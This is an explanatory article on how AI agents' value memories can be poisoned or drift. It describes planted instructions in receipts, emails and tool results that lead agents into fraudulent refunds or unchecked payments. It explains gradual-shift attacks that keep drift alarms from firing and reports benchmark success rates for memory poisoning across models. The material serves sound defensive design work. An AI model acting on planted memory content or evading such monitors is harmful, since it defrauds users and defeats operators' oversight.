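# Slowly updated value memory in AI agents as an attack surface and a source of drift

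## What a value memory is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. It may search the web, edit files, send messages or pay invoices, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Training sets the model's internal parameters, and after that the model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works with the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. An agent that needs information from an earlier session therefore needs long-term memory, in which software around the model saves information during one session and puts it back into the context window in a later one.

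Some agents keep a value memory, a running summary of their past conduct that they use as a reference for acting well. It may be a row of numbers, such as average scores for honesty and fairness, or a text file in which the agent describes its own character and revises the description over time. An agent that works for months should behave roughly the same way throughout, and a record of its earlier behaviour helps it do so. But because the record comes from the agent's own conduct, anyone who can influence that conduct can also influence the standard. Ordinary errors can also shift the standard as they accumulate, even without an attacker.

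### Remembering facts and remembering conduct

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. At each step the agent receives an input, reads the relevant part of its memory and acts. An update procedure then produces the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action and its outcome. Besides appending, this procedure may summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions or delete entries. Because the agent's decisions determine what enters its memory, and that memory shapes its next decisions, Du notes that one bad write can do damage for many steps.

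The loop is useful for most purposes. A debugging assistant that remembers that a fix crashed the program on Friday can avoid trying it again on Monday.

Researchers use terms from psychology to classify what a memory contains. Episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds general knowledge, and procedural memory holds skills and routines. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) summarizes them as "what happened", "what is known" and "how to act". For example, if a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, those corrections are episodes, which an agent may condense into the general fact that this user writes the day before the month.

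A value memory combines two of these categories, because its material is episodic but the agent uses it more like procedural memory. An error in the note about dates puts the wrong date on a letter, and the user can point to the mistake. An error in a note such as "I give people bad news plainly" affects every conversation that contains bad news. It is also harder to correct, because the evidence for what the agent is like is its conduct, which the note has already influenced.

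Whether a file is a value memory depends on how the agent uses it, whatever its name or format. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent's description of itself. That description may be in external memory, the context window or the model's parameters, but the key question is how the system uses information about itself and its past. So replacing the underlying model may change how the agent acts on its stored self-description, even though most of that description stays in place.

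The boundary between values and ordinary facts is also blurry. The forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of an agent that concludes that the word "people" covers some animals or some AI systems, and stores that conclusion. Its commitment to be helpful and harmless to people would keep the same wording, but the agent would apply it very differently. Some entries in a store of facts can therefore act as value memory, and a reviewer who inspects only the file with "values" in its name may miss them.

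### Two forms of value memory

In the numeric form, a scoring program, often a second language model, rates each turn (one input and the agent's response to it) on a list of values. The program multiplies each score by a weight for that value's importance, and the resulting list of numbers is the turn's conduct vector. The memory is a running average of these vectors. Amaya's *I Built a Feedback Loop That Coaches LLMs at Runtime Using NumPy* describes SAFi, an open-source example that scores responses from −1 to +1 on values such as prudence and justice, averages the scores over time and puts a short coaching note into the next prompt.

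In the text form, the memory is prose that the agent can edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is written for a personal assistant with access to its user's messages and files. It is titled "Who You Are" and ends with an instruction to update the file "as you learn who you are". People write the first version of such a file, and it becomes a value memory to the extent that the agent rewrites it in light of its own behaviour. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running OpenClaw in an isolated environment, lists separate files for the agent's character, its user and its general memory. The agent reads them at the start of every session and can edit them.

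The numeric form permits exact calculation, so most of the arithmetic about value memories concerns it. Its usual update rule is the exponential moving average, a running average in which old observations fade gradually and never quite vanish. For each value the rule is

μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ

Here μₜ₋₁ is the memory before the turn, xₜ is the turn's new score and μₜ is the memory afterwards. The retention factor β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old memory kept at each update, and the new score makes up the remaining 1 − β. With SAFi's default of β = 0.9, the updated memory is 90% old memory and 10% new score.

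Take a single value, say candour, with a weight of 1 and a memory of 0.8. The agent then has three worse turns in a row, each with a score of 0.5:

- After turn 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77
- After turn 2: 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.693 + 0.05 = 0.743
- After turn 3: 0.9 × 0.743 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6687 + 0.05 = 0.7187

The conduct score fell by 0.3 at once, while the memory fell by about 0.08 over three turns. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the steps shrink from 0.03 to 0.027 to 0.0243. If the agent keeps scoring 0.5, the memory will settle at about 0.5. A reader who saw only the memory at that point could not tell that 0.8 had once been normal.

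In a text file, new content also slowly replaces old, but no setting like β gives the speed. How much of the old description survives a rewrite depends on the instructions for rewriting it, the length limit and what the model happens to keep.

### What the agent's conduct is compared with

A memory that the system updates from the agent's recent conduct is a moving baseline. A fixed anchor is a reference that someone sets once and that changes only through an authorised decision. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of language-model agents living together over long periods, contains both. It gives each agent a fixed initial profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that starts as a copy. The agent can edit the current profile only when the program asks it to reflect, and it sees both profiles whenever it chooses an action.

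An agent's standard for consistent behaviour can shift even when its list of values is fixed. Amaya's *The Five Faculties* describes a later version of SAFi that keeps its policies and value weights in a component that is read-only while the agent runs. However, this version measures drift by comparing each turn with the moving average. So although the weight given to justice is fixed, how just the agent has to be for its behaviour to pass as consistent depends on that average.

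Drift here means a lasting change in an agent's conduct or value memory from its starting point, whether or not anyone caused the change. Identifying drift requires a record of that starting point, which a baseline that keeps changing does not preserve. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly measures drift as the distance between the current memory and a separate reference record that the system treats as the truth.

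The simplest way to act on such a distance is a threshold alarm, which fires when a single measurement exceeds a set limit. It works the same way with either kind of reference, but what it can detect depends heavily on which one is used.

Factory engineers have used exponential moving averages since the 1950s. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces the method to a 1959 article by Roberts. On a standard chart, the engineer plots the average and compares it with a fixed target. In a value memory with an alarm like SAFi's, the average is the target, and the alarm compares the newest observation with it.

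### Three ways to fail

The quickest failure is a single poisoned entry. Memory poisoning means storing false or harmful content in an agent's long-term memory so that it shapes later behaviour. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, illustrates it with an invented customer-service agent. A customer attaches a receipt that tells the agent, in microscopic print, to remember that refunds above $500 for a certain user need no checks. The agent handles the ticket normally and stores the instruction with its summary. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs.

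In a value memory, an attacker could plant vaguer text and it would still work. "I trust long-standing customers and do not slow them down with checks" contains no name or sum, and it reads like a character trait. Once such a line is in memory, the agent may keep using it as legitimate guidance. For this reason, *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by the software security non-profit OWASP, urges developers to protect memory as carefully as they protect credentials.

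The numeric form resists this failure better if the attacker can reach the memory only through the agent's scored behaviour. When β = 0.9, even a turn with the worst possible score, −1, lowers a memory of 0.8 only to 0.62, and later good turns raise it again. An attacker who can write to the stored numbers directly isn't limited in this way.

An attacker can get around the averaging with a gradual-shift attack, which shifts a moving baseline through many small inputs that each pass as normal. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agents, includes a scenario in which an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory until the system classes malicious activity as normal. No single entry has to look false or harmful, and deleting any one would repair almost nothing because the damage comes from their combined effect.

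Drift can also occur without an attacker. Du gives the example of an agent that repeatedly condenses its history to save space. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly, the live one that customers depend on. Because that rule rarely comes up, it may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. An agent can also make a mistake, record it as normal practice, then read the record and repeat the mistake, which now appears better supported. Chu distinguishes this kind of drift from attacks that plant a payload, since it leaves no payload to find, and argues that only comparisons across hundreds of sessions will reveal it.

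A gradual-shift attack and unaided drift can look identical on a graph, but they need different remedies. Blocking the route by which an attacker's content enters the memory stops the attack, but doesn't keep a summary from gradually degrading on its own.

### Why an alarm can stay silent

Suppose the memory for one value is 0.80, β is 0.9, and a threshold alarm fires when a new score differs from the memory by more than 0.10. If the agent scores 0.08 below the current memory on every turn, each update lowers the memory by a tenth of that gap, or 0.008.

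| Turn | Memory before the turn | New score | Distance from memory | Distance from the original 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.696 | 0.080 | 0.104 |
| 25 | 0.608 | 0.528 | 0.080 | 0.272 |
| 50 | 0.408 | 0.328 | 0.080 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 0.008 | −0.072 | 0.080 | 0.872 |

The score stays the same distance from the memory, so the alarm never fires. By turn 100 the score is below zero. On a scale from −1 to +1, this means the agent has gone from mostly upholding the value to slightly violating it. If the alarm used the same limit but measured distance from a fixed anchor at 0.80, it would fire on turn 4.

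Gradual drift can move the memory a long way without setting off the alarm, whereas an abrupt lapse triggers the alarm at once but hardly moves the memory. For example, one turn with a score of 0.30 is 0.50 away from the memory but lowers it only to 0.75.

The decline continues only while each new score falls below the latest memory, not just the original one. If the agent dropped to 0.72 and stayed there, the memory would settle at 0.72 and the decline would end. An attacker can keep the decline going, but it can also continue without one if the agent takes the memory as its standard and regularly falls slightly below it. Real scores vary from turn to turn, so an occasional bad turn might trigger the alarm by chance, but an operator who looked only at that turn would find a small deviation from a recent average.

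A fixed anchor also triggers the alarm when the agent's conduct changes for a good reason, for instance because the operator wants a blunter assistant. Someone then has to decide whether to move the anchor.

### The order of decisions

The choices in a value memory depend on one another, so a designer, or a reviewer judging someone else's design, does best to take them in this order:

1. What the memory records, and how fast it updates. Scores and prose fail differently, and β sets the pace of everything that follows.
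2. Who can write to it. A write channel is any route by which content enters the memory, including a conversation, a document, a tool result or the agent's own summary.
3. How far an attacker with access to those channels could move the memory, and in how many turns.
4. Whether the memory drifts when nobody attacks it. Without that measurement, an operator cannot tell an attack from ordinary wear.
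5. What to compare conduct with: a moving baseline, a fixed anchor or some combination.
6. Which alarm to use, and where to set its limit. The answers to points 3 and 4 give the size and speed of the change that it has to detect.
7. How to repair the memory after something has gone wrong. The repair comes last, but it usually needs a copy from before the damage, so the designer has to arrange for dated copies before the first update.

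## Choosing what the memory records and how fast it updates

The designer of a numeric value memory must decide which values to score, which turns to count and how much weight to give each turn. Nelson Amaya's SAFi is a useful example because its formulas and code are public and some of its design choices have consequences that are easy to miss.

### From an answer to a stored number

The paper *SAFi* divides the work among four components, with names borrowed from classical accounts of the mind:

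1. The Intellect, a language model, drafts an answer.
2. The Will, a second model, approves or blocks the draft. If it blocks the draft, the user gets a refusal message instead.
3. The Conscience, a third model, scores the approved answer on each of the agent's values.
4. The Spirit, a short program with no language model in it, updates the memory from those scores and writes a coaching note, which goes into the Intellect's next prompt.

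The Spirit first computes the turn's conduct vector:

pₜ = w ⊙ sₜ

Here sₜ is the list of scores, w is the list of weights, which add up to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The program then adds pₜ to the moving average μₜ by the usual update rule. Finally, it measures how far the turn departed from the memory as it stood before the update:

dₜ = 1 − cos(pₜ, μₜ₋₁)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so dₜ runs from 0 to 2. Amaya interprets a drift near 0 as consistent behaviour and a drift near 1 as a significant change.

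The paper's example is a financial assistant with four values. The client's best interest has a weight of 0.4, while prudence, transparency and objectivity have 0.2 each. If the assistant has always scored 1 on every value, its memory is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). An answer that scores 0 on transparency and 1 on the rest lowers the transparency entry to 0.18 and leaves the others unchanged.

The memory's entries already include the weights, so they are easy to misread. An entry of 0.2 can mean a perfect record on prudence or a mediocre one on the client's best interest. The same confusion can affect the coaching note, which gives an overall score, the drift and the agent's weakest value. Amaya's sample note gives justice a "very low" score of 0.21. That would be poor as a raw score, but as a memory entry for a value with a weight of 0.25, it would be 84% of the maximum. A program that writes these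 notes from the memory should first divide each entry by its weight, or it will keep prompting the agent to improve on values that merely have lower weights.

In the paper's design, the Conscience scores only approved answers, so blocked drafts never reach the memory. The drafting model could produce more and more violations, and as long as the Will blocked them, the memory would look as healthy as before. The coaching note is meant to reduce the number of blocked drafts, but an operator has to count them separately to find out whether it does.

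The Conscience also attaches a confidence level to each score. SAFi gives uncertain scores less weight in the overall score but ignores confidence when computing the conduct vector, so a low-confidence score changes the memory as much as a high-confidence one.

Scores of 0 cause a further problem if the scorer also gives them to values that did not come up. Suppose a question concerns only the client's best interest, and the assistant answers it perfectly. The conduct vector is then (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the other three entries in the memory and produces a drift of 0.24, although nothing went wrong. It is safer to leave an entry unchanged when its value does not apply.

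SAFi has changed since the paper. Amaya's *The Five Faculties*, from June 2026, describes a Will that is ordinary code with no language model. Scores, which the earlier paper limited to −1, 0 and 1, can now fall anywhere between −1 and +1. Scoring also now happens before delivery. In the project's documentation as of January 2026, which ecosyste.ms' *SAFi* reproduces, the Conscience scored answers after delivery. In the June version, a low score on a draft triggers one rewrite, which the system also scores.

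With that change, the designer must choose whether the memory records first drafts, the answers users receive, or both. A cautious designer would store both, because the final answers show how the whole system behaves after correction, while the drafts show what the model tends to do on its own. The drafts would also reveal a model that was getting worse while its rewrites stayed good.

### How quickly old conduct fades

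The half-life of a memory is the number of turns after which an observation counts for half as much as it did at first. For an exponential moving average, it is ln 0.5 / ln β. The table compares three settings for a single value with a weight of 1. The last column assumes that the memory has fallen to 0.2 and that the agent then scores 0.8 on every turn.

| β | Share of the newest turn | Half-life | Memory of 0.8 after one turn at −1 | Turns to climb from 0.2 to 0.7 |
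|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | about 7 turns | 0.62 | about 17 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 69 turns | 0.782 | about 178 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | about 693 turns | 0.798 | about 1,790 |

A high β makes the memory steadier. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.3, the memory's standard deviation is about 0.07 at β = 0.9 but less than 0.01 at β = 0.999. But a high β also makes errors last longer. A memory that takes 1,790 turns to recover from damage will give the agent a poor standard for most of that time, and it will be just as slow to adopt a change that the operator wants.

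SAFi's default update rate is fast for a memory meant to represent character. At β = 0.9, the latest 20 turns make up 88% of the memory, so one long conversation can replace nearly all of it. That may suit a coaching note, which should respond to recent mistakes, but it makes the memory a weak basis for judging whether an agent still behaves as it did last month.

A slowly updated memory is inaccurate at first because its initial value takes a long time to fade. Suppose the memory starts at zero, β is 0.999 and the agent scores 0.8 every time. After 1,600 turns the memory is only 0.64, because the initial zero still has a fifth of the weight. Dividing the memory by 1 − βᵗ, where t is the number of turns so far, removes this error. Another solution is to start the memory at the agent's average score from a supervised trial period.

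It also helps to convert the half-life into days. A half-life of 693 turns lasts about a week at 100 turns a day, but more than two months at ten turns a day. If the operator wants the memory to cover a fixed period, they have to adjust β as the number of turns per day changes.

Whatever the setting, a lasting change in conduct still becomes the new standard in the end. β determines only how long that takes.

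### Changes that cosine drift misses

Cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A conduct vector's direction reflects the balance among the values, and its length reflects how strongly the agent upheld them. If an agent starts upholding every value less strongly, by the same proportion, its measured drift is zero.

The next table works this out for the financial assistant's weights. For comparison, it also gives the straight-line distance between the conduct vector and the memory, and SAFi's overall score. The Spirit calculates that score by adding up the weighted scores, discounting uncertain ones and putting the result on a scale from 1 to 10. The figures assume full confidence and a linear scale, on which −1 becomes 1 and +1 becomes 10.

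| Change in the scores | Cosine drift | Straight-line distance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four values fall from 0.9 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.32 | 9.55 → 6.85 |
| One low-weight value falls from 1 to 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 10 → 9.1 |
| The main value falls from 1 to 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 10 → 8.2 |
| One low-weight value falls from 1 to −1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 10 → 8.2 |
| The main value falls from 1 to −1 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 10 → 6.4 |

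Losing a low-weight value entirely produces a cosine drift of only 0.07, while the harmless question about the client's best interest produces 0.24. Any drift limit low enough to flag the loss would therefore also flag the harmless question.

The overall score does reflect the uniform fall, but it lets good scores compensate for bad ones. An assistant that completely ignores its client's best interest still gets 8.2 out of 10, which is higher than the score of an assistant that is mediocre at everything. Using both numbers together is therefore much better than relying on either alone. The straight-line distance responds to all five changes and takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

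In the June 2026 version of SAFi, Amaya gives the Will an alignment score between 0 and 1, and the Will orders a rewrite when the score falls below 0.5. If that scale is also even, 0.5 corresponds to a weighted average of zero, and none of the five changes lowers the average that far. The uniform fall to 0.3 would score 0.65. However, a score of −1 on any value the operator has marked as non-negotiable blocks the answer, so the last change in the table would trigger a block if the client's best interest were marked this way.

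Adding more values makes the loss of any one harder to detect. When an agent with a perfect record loses value i entirely, the drift is 1 − √(1 − wᵢ²/Σw²), where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, the drift is 0.13 for four values, 0.05 for ten, and 0.03 for twenty. A designer who wants a long list of values should track each one separately as well as in the combined vector.

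Suppose that all four scores decline slowly, always staying 0.08 below the remembered average, which starts at 0.80, as in the earlier example of a silent alarm. Cosine drift stays at 0 for the first 90 turns. When the scores turn negative while the memory is still positive, it jumps to 2 for nine turns. Once the memory turns negative too, drift returns to 0, indicating perfect consistency, even though the agent now slightly violates all four of its values.

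### What SAFi's tests measured

The *SAFi* paper reports a test with 200 prompts, half for the financial assistant and half for a health guide. Some were ordinary questions within the agent's job, some were off-topic, and others, such as a request for a diagnosis, were meant to make the agent break a rule. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote SAFi's drafts, answered the same prompts alone, with all the rules and values in its instructions.

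| Prompts | SAFi, both agents | Model alone, finance | Model alone, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 of 81 (98.8%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Off-topic | 39 of 39 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Traps | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| All | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 91 of 100 (91%) |

Most of the difference comes from the traps. In one, a user with a $75,000 salary asked how expensive a house they could afford, and the model on its own estimated $250,000 to $280,000, though its instructions forbade personal financial advice.

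This is decent evidence that a separate check on each answer helps, but it is no evidence about the memory, because a prompt counted as a success if the final decision, to approve or to block, matched the one the testers had fixed in advance. The value scores, moving average, drift measure and coaching note were not used in the marking. The paper acknowledges this and calls a long-term test of the memory the most critical next step.

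The results also may not apply to the current version, because the Will in the test was a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ordinary code has since replaced it. *The Five Faculties* still cites a 30-point advantage on adversarial prompts, which equals the gap between SAFi and the unaided model on the financial traps in the older test.

The figure that concerns the memory comes from live use, where Amaya reports 97.9% long-term consistency over 1,600 interactions, during which the Will blocked 20 responses. Amaya gives no comparison with the coaching switched off, so the figure cannot show that the coaching caused the consistency. Amaya also gives no formula for consistency. If it means one minus the average drift, an agent that got steadily worse at everything could score close to 100%.

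The kind of traffic matters as well. An earlier count from the project, listed on ecosyste.ms, covers more than 1,435 interactions in public tests where people on Reddit and Discord tried to make the agents break their rules. That count also includes 20 blocked responses, so these tests probably supplied much of the later total. The attackers succeeded twice, both times against a tutor that must not give away answers. In one case, the tutor gave away the answer in its refusal, which began "Instead of telling you 1+1=2". Such attempts are sudden, so withstanding them is little evidence that an agent can resist a change that takes hundreds of turns.

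Amaya also recalls that the drift measure once exposed a weakness in an agent's reasoning about justice before an opponent exploited it in a debate. This one success shows that the measure can be useful, but we would need a count of its false alarms and misses to know how often.

### How OpenClaw keeps character and memory in text

OpenClaw, a personal assistant, keeps its character in a file called SOUL.md and has no scores or averages. The *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends that the file cover tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and how blunt the agent usually is. It advises against including a life story or a log of changes, and it puts operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, decisions and short summaries, while dated daily notes hold the details.

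The files reach the agent at different times. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md loads in every session, but MEMORY.md loads only in private sessions with the main user. This protects the user's privacy, but if the agent saves a lesson such as "let other people finish before I answer in a group chat" in MEMORY.md, the lesson will be missing from group chats. The daily notes mostly stay out of the context window until the agent searches for them. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a helper agent given part of a task receives neither SOUL.md nor MEMORY.md.

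The length of a memory file also matters, because OpenClaw by default shortens any file over 20,000 characters to fit that limit before putting it into the context window. The full text remains on disk, so a reviewer who opens the file may see a commitment that the agent does not.

The documentation is inconsistent about who may edit these files. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* reserves AGENTS.md and the other instruction files for humans, while changes to MEMORY.md come from a scheduled clean-up called dreaming or from a user's direct request. But the template for SOUL.md invites the agent to revise that file and tell the user when it does. Another OpenClaw template has the agent edit MEMORY.md "freely" in private sessions and add lessons to AGENTS.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a description by a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, states that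 an agent can edit any of the files. OpenClaw acknowledges that the controls on dreaming do not prevent tools with access to the files from writing to them directly. A designer should therefore go by the file permissions, since an attacker who can prompt such an edit need not follow the intended procedure.

A text memory also changes at a less predictable speed than an averaged one. The personality guide includes a prompt that has the agent rewrite SOUL.md with stronger opinions and "delete every rule that sounds corporate". One such edit can remove most of the old description, which no single turn can do to a SAFi memory at β = 0.9. The edit could also remove an important rule about confirming payments because it sounds corporate.

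MEMORY.md changes more gradually. During dreaming, OpenClaw ranks notes partly by how recent they are and how often the agent has retrieved them, and a language model then merges duplicates and removes outdated entries. The software rejects a rewrite that drops more than a set fraction of the existing entries. Like β, this limit guarantees that a minimum share of the old memory survives, but it only counts entries and does not check whether their meaning has survived repeated summaries. Because the ranking favors notes the agent retrieves often, a value such as a rule for rare emergencies may never be added to MEMORY.md unless the user asks for it.

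Designers also choose when a saved change takes effect. OpenClaw refreshes MEMORY.md on every turn, so corrections and mistakes both take effect immediately. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that the Hermes agent adds a newly saved memory to its standing instructions only from the next session. The delay gives someone a chance to review the entry first.

### What text can express and numbers cannot

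Suppose a user wants an agent to be blunt about code and gentle about medical results, and the agent does this, scoring 0.9 for candour on code and 0.1 on medical results. If the two kinds of conversation are equally common, the average score settles around 0.5, which describes neither. A memory that stores text instead of an average can record the rule correctly in one sentence.

Text can also record when an instruction applies, when it expires and who gave it. OpenClaw recommends including such details in any note that affects future actions. In one of its examples, the agent leaves a piece of software alone until a migration plan is ready. A vector of averages cannot record such conditions. It can show that the agent has become less cautious, but not that the user asked for this on Tuesday and only for one project.

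Text memory has no natural measure of how far it has moved. Changing "always ask before sending money" to "usually ask before sending money" alters one word but removes most of the protection, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged. An operator can compute exactly how far a numeric memory has moved, but has to read a text file, or have a model read it, to know whether its meaning has changed.

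The two forms work best together, with text setting out the standard, its conditions and its exceptions, and numbers recording how well the agent has met it. For this to work, the designer must keep the raw scores for every turn, since averages computed with one β or one set of weights cannot be recomputed with another. Rules that must never fail belong outside the memory. According to OpenClaw's documentation, memory "does not enforce policy", and approval settings and sandboxing provide the hard limits. These controls work the same way whatever the memory contains.

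## Finding out who can write to the memory

A reviewer can start from the stored memory and list every person, program and document that can change it, including any that the official update procedure leaves out. For each one, the reviewer should ask who controls the content, what filters it before storage, and how the agent treats it afterwards.

### Listing the write channels

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what decides its content:

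1. Some text explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
2. The agent has a standing instruction to save useful information, so it judges whatever it reads.
3. The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model condenses the session into a shorter record. This is called compaction.
4. The agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a reusable procedure, known as a skill.

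An outsider can use all four routes without access to the memory, because the agent reads web pages, emails and files that outsiders wrote. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, lists two further routes. Someone may alter the stored memory directly, and shared memory may carry one user's content into another's sessions even when there is no attacker.

The table applies the reviewer's three questions to a personal assistant that keeps its value memory as text.

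| Channel | Who controls the content | Usual filter | How the agent later regards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to remember something | The user, or anyone who can write as the user | Little or none | The user's wish |
| Email, web page or tool result | Whoever wrote it | The agent's own judgement | A fact or preference, often with no source |
| Summary of a session | Everyone whose text was in the session | The model's sense of what is important | The agent's own account |
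| Record of a finished task | The agent, and anyone who shaped the task | Whether the task seemed to succeed | A method that works |
| Direct edit | Anyone with write permission, including the agent's tools | File permissions | The same as the rest of the file |

The last column is especially important for a value memory, because once an agent has put a stranger's claim into its own words, the note looks like something the agent learned about itself.

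Dash and colleagues attribute these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from information and loses track of which statement came from which source. Another two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't distinguish between sources when asking for a summary.

The other five are in the surrounding software. It puts all sources into one context window, and it stores whatever the model decides to save without a further check. Outside content can trigger compaction just by being long. The software also stores new skills without inspecting them. Finally, some agents refine their skills after each use and treat every error-free run as confirming all the steps, including a planted one. A planted line in a self-description can be reinforced in the same way.

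### Writing, retrieval and use

Suppose a supplier's email implies that the assistant normally pays this supplier without checking the account number. For the attack to work, the assistant must save that claim with its meaning intact, a later session must load the note into the context window, and the model must act on it. But the assistant may record only that an invoice arrived, a later search may return other notes, or the model may read the note and still ask the user to confirm the payment.

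In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the entry has no effect until it becomes relevant in a later conversation. They paired documents with 700 false memories about the user, using wording that an automated search had tuned to get such entries saved. Of the 700 memories, 500 concerned the assistant's conversational behaviour, including its preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned its actions. The table covers the behavioural memories, in tests where the model managed its own memory and the later request was on a related topic.

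| Model | Stored | Retrieved once stored | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory but used the smallest share of those it retrieved, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest but used most of those it retrieved. A reviewer who ranked models only by how often they store false memories would therefore get the order wrong. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of them, but multiplying its rates for storage, retrieval and use gives about a 50% chance that a false memory changes a related conversation.

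When a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the behavioural attacks succeeded from start to finish in 41.0–73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of unrelated ones. For entries about actions, the success rates were 3.0–66.0% in related conversations and 0–5% in unrelated ones.

A value memory that loads in every session has no retrieval stage to protect it. It still has some protection, because the models used only 0–6% of retrieved behavioural entries in conversations about something else. But a general statement about how the agent treats people is relevant to many more conversations than a preference for one brand of drink, so that range probably understates the risk to a value memory.

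The software around the model also affects what it stores. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer entries when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document layout and memory tools of a rival product. They also took 25 attacks that had already worked in their tests and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, where 24 succeeded on each.

### How the agent's design changes the odds

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and seven kinds of work, such as email and file handling. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both. On average, 50.46% of attacks got an entry into memory, which they counted as success, and 41.05% of those entries influenced a later session.

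| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that waits for an ordinary "yes" from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
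| A plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| A false record of past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |

OpenClaw did not support automatic skill creation, so the last class does not apply. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The two agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and adds saved memory to its standing instructions at the start of each session. In these tests, OpenClaw had to search its memory before an entry could have an effect.

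The Hermes figures are probably the better guide for a poisoned line in SOUL.md, because that file loads in every session. They are still rough, because Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing they supplied the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having the agent fetch it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and varies the memory system. The benchmark contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The attacker adds text to one tool result, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna and attack wording that had not been tuned, four of the five memory systems stored the injected content at least 97% of the time. Mem0, which extracts short facts, stored it 61% of the time. However, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 8–21% of later tasks.

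Part of the loss happened between storage and retrieval. In one banking run, the memory system Graphiti kept the planted text word for word, but its searches returned only short facts that left out the instruction. Even when a system retrieved the planted text, the agent usually ignored it. Tuning the wording to each memory system raised the share of affected tasks in all five systems, to between 9% and 46%. The tuned text also worked on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, though it barely affected some combinations of model and memory system.

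The results for Letta are particularly relevant to value memories because Letta keeps a block of core memory that it shows the model in every session. In sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the poison's effect faded in the other four systems, but in Letta it continued to affect about 15% of tasks. But when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the poison affected none of Letta's later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing entries influenced what Letta moved into its core memory. If other systems behave similarly, a value memory is easiest to poison when it is new, and an entry that gets in early may last. This is a further reason to fill the memory during a supervised trial period.

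A full memory did not completely protect the other systems. In Memora, the poison affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but those tasks were spread over 45% of the sequences.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the poison spread within the memory. An agent that retrieves a planted instruction and follows it may save its own action, creating a second entry with the same content. With tuned wording in the system A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one entry created this way. Deleting the original entry would have left these entries in place.

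### False records of past success

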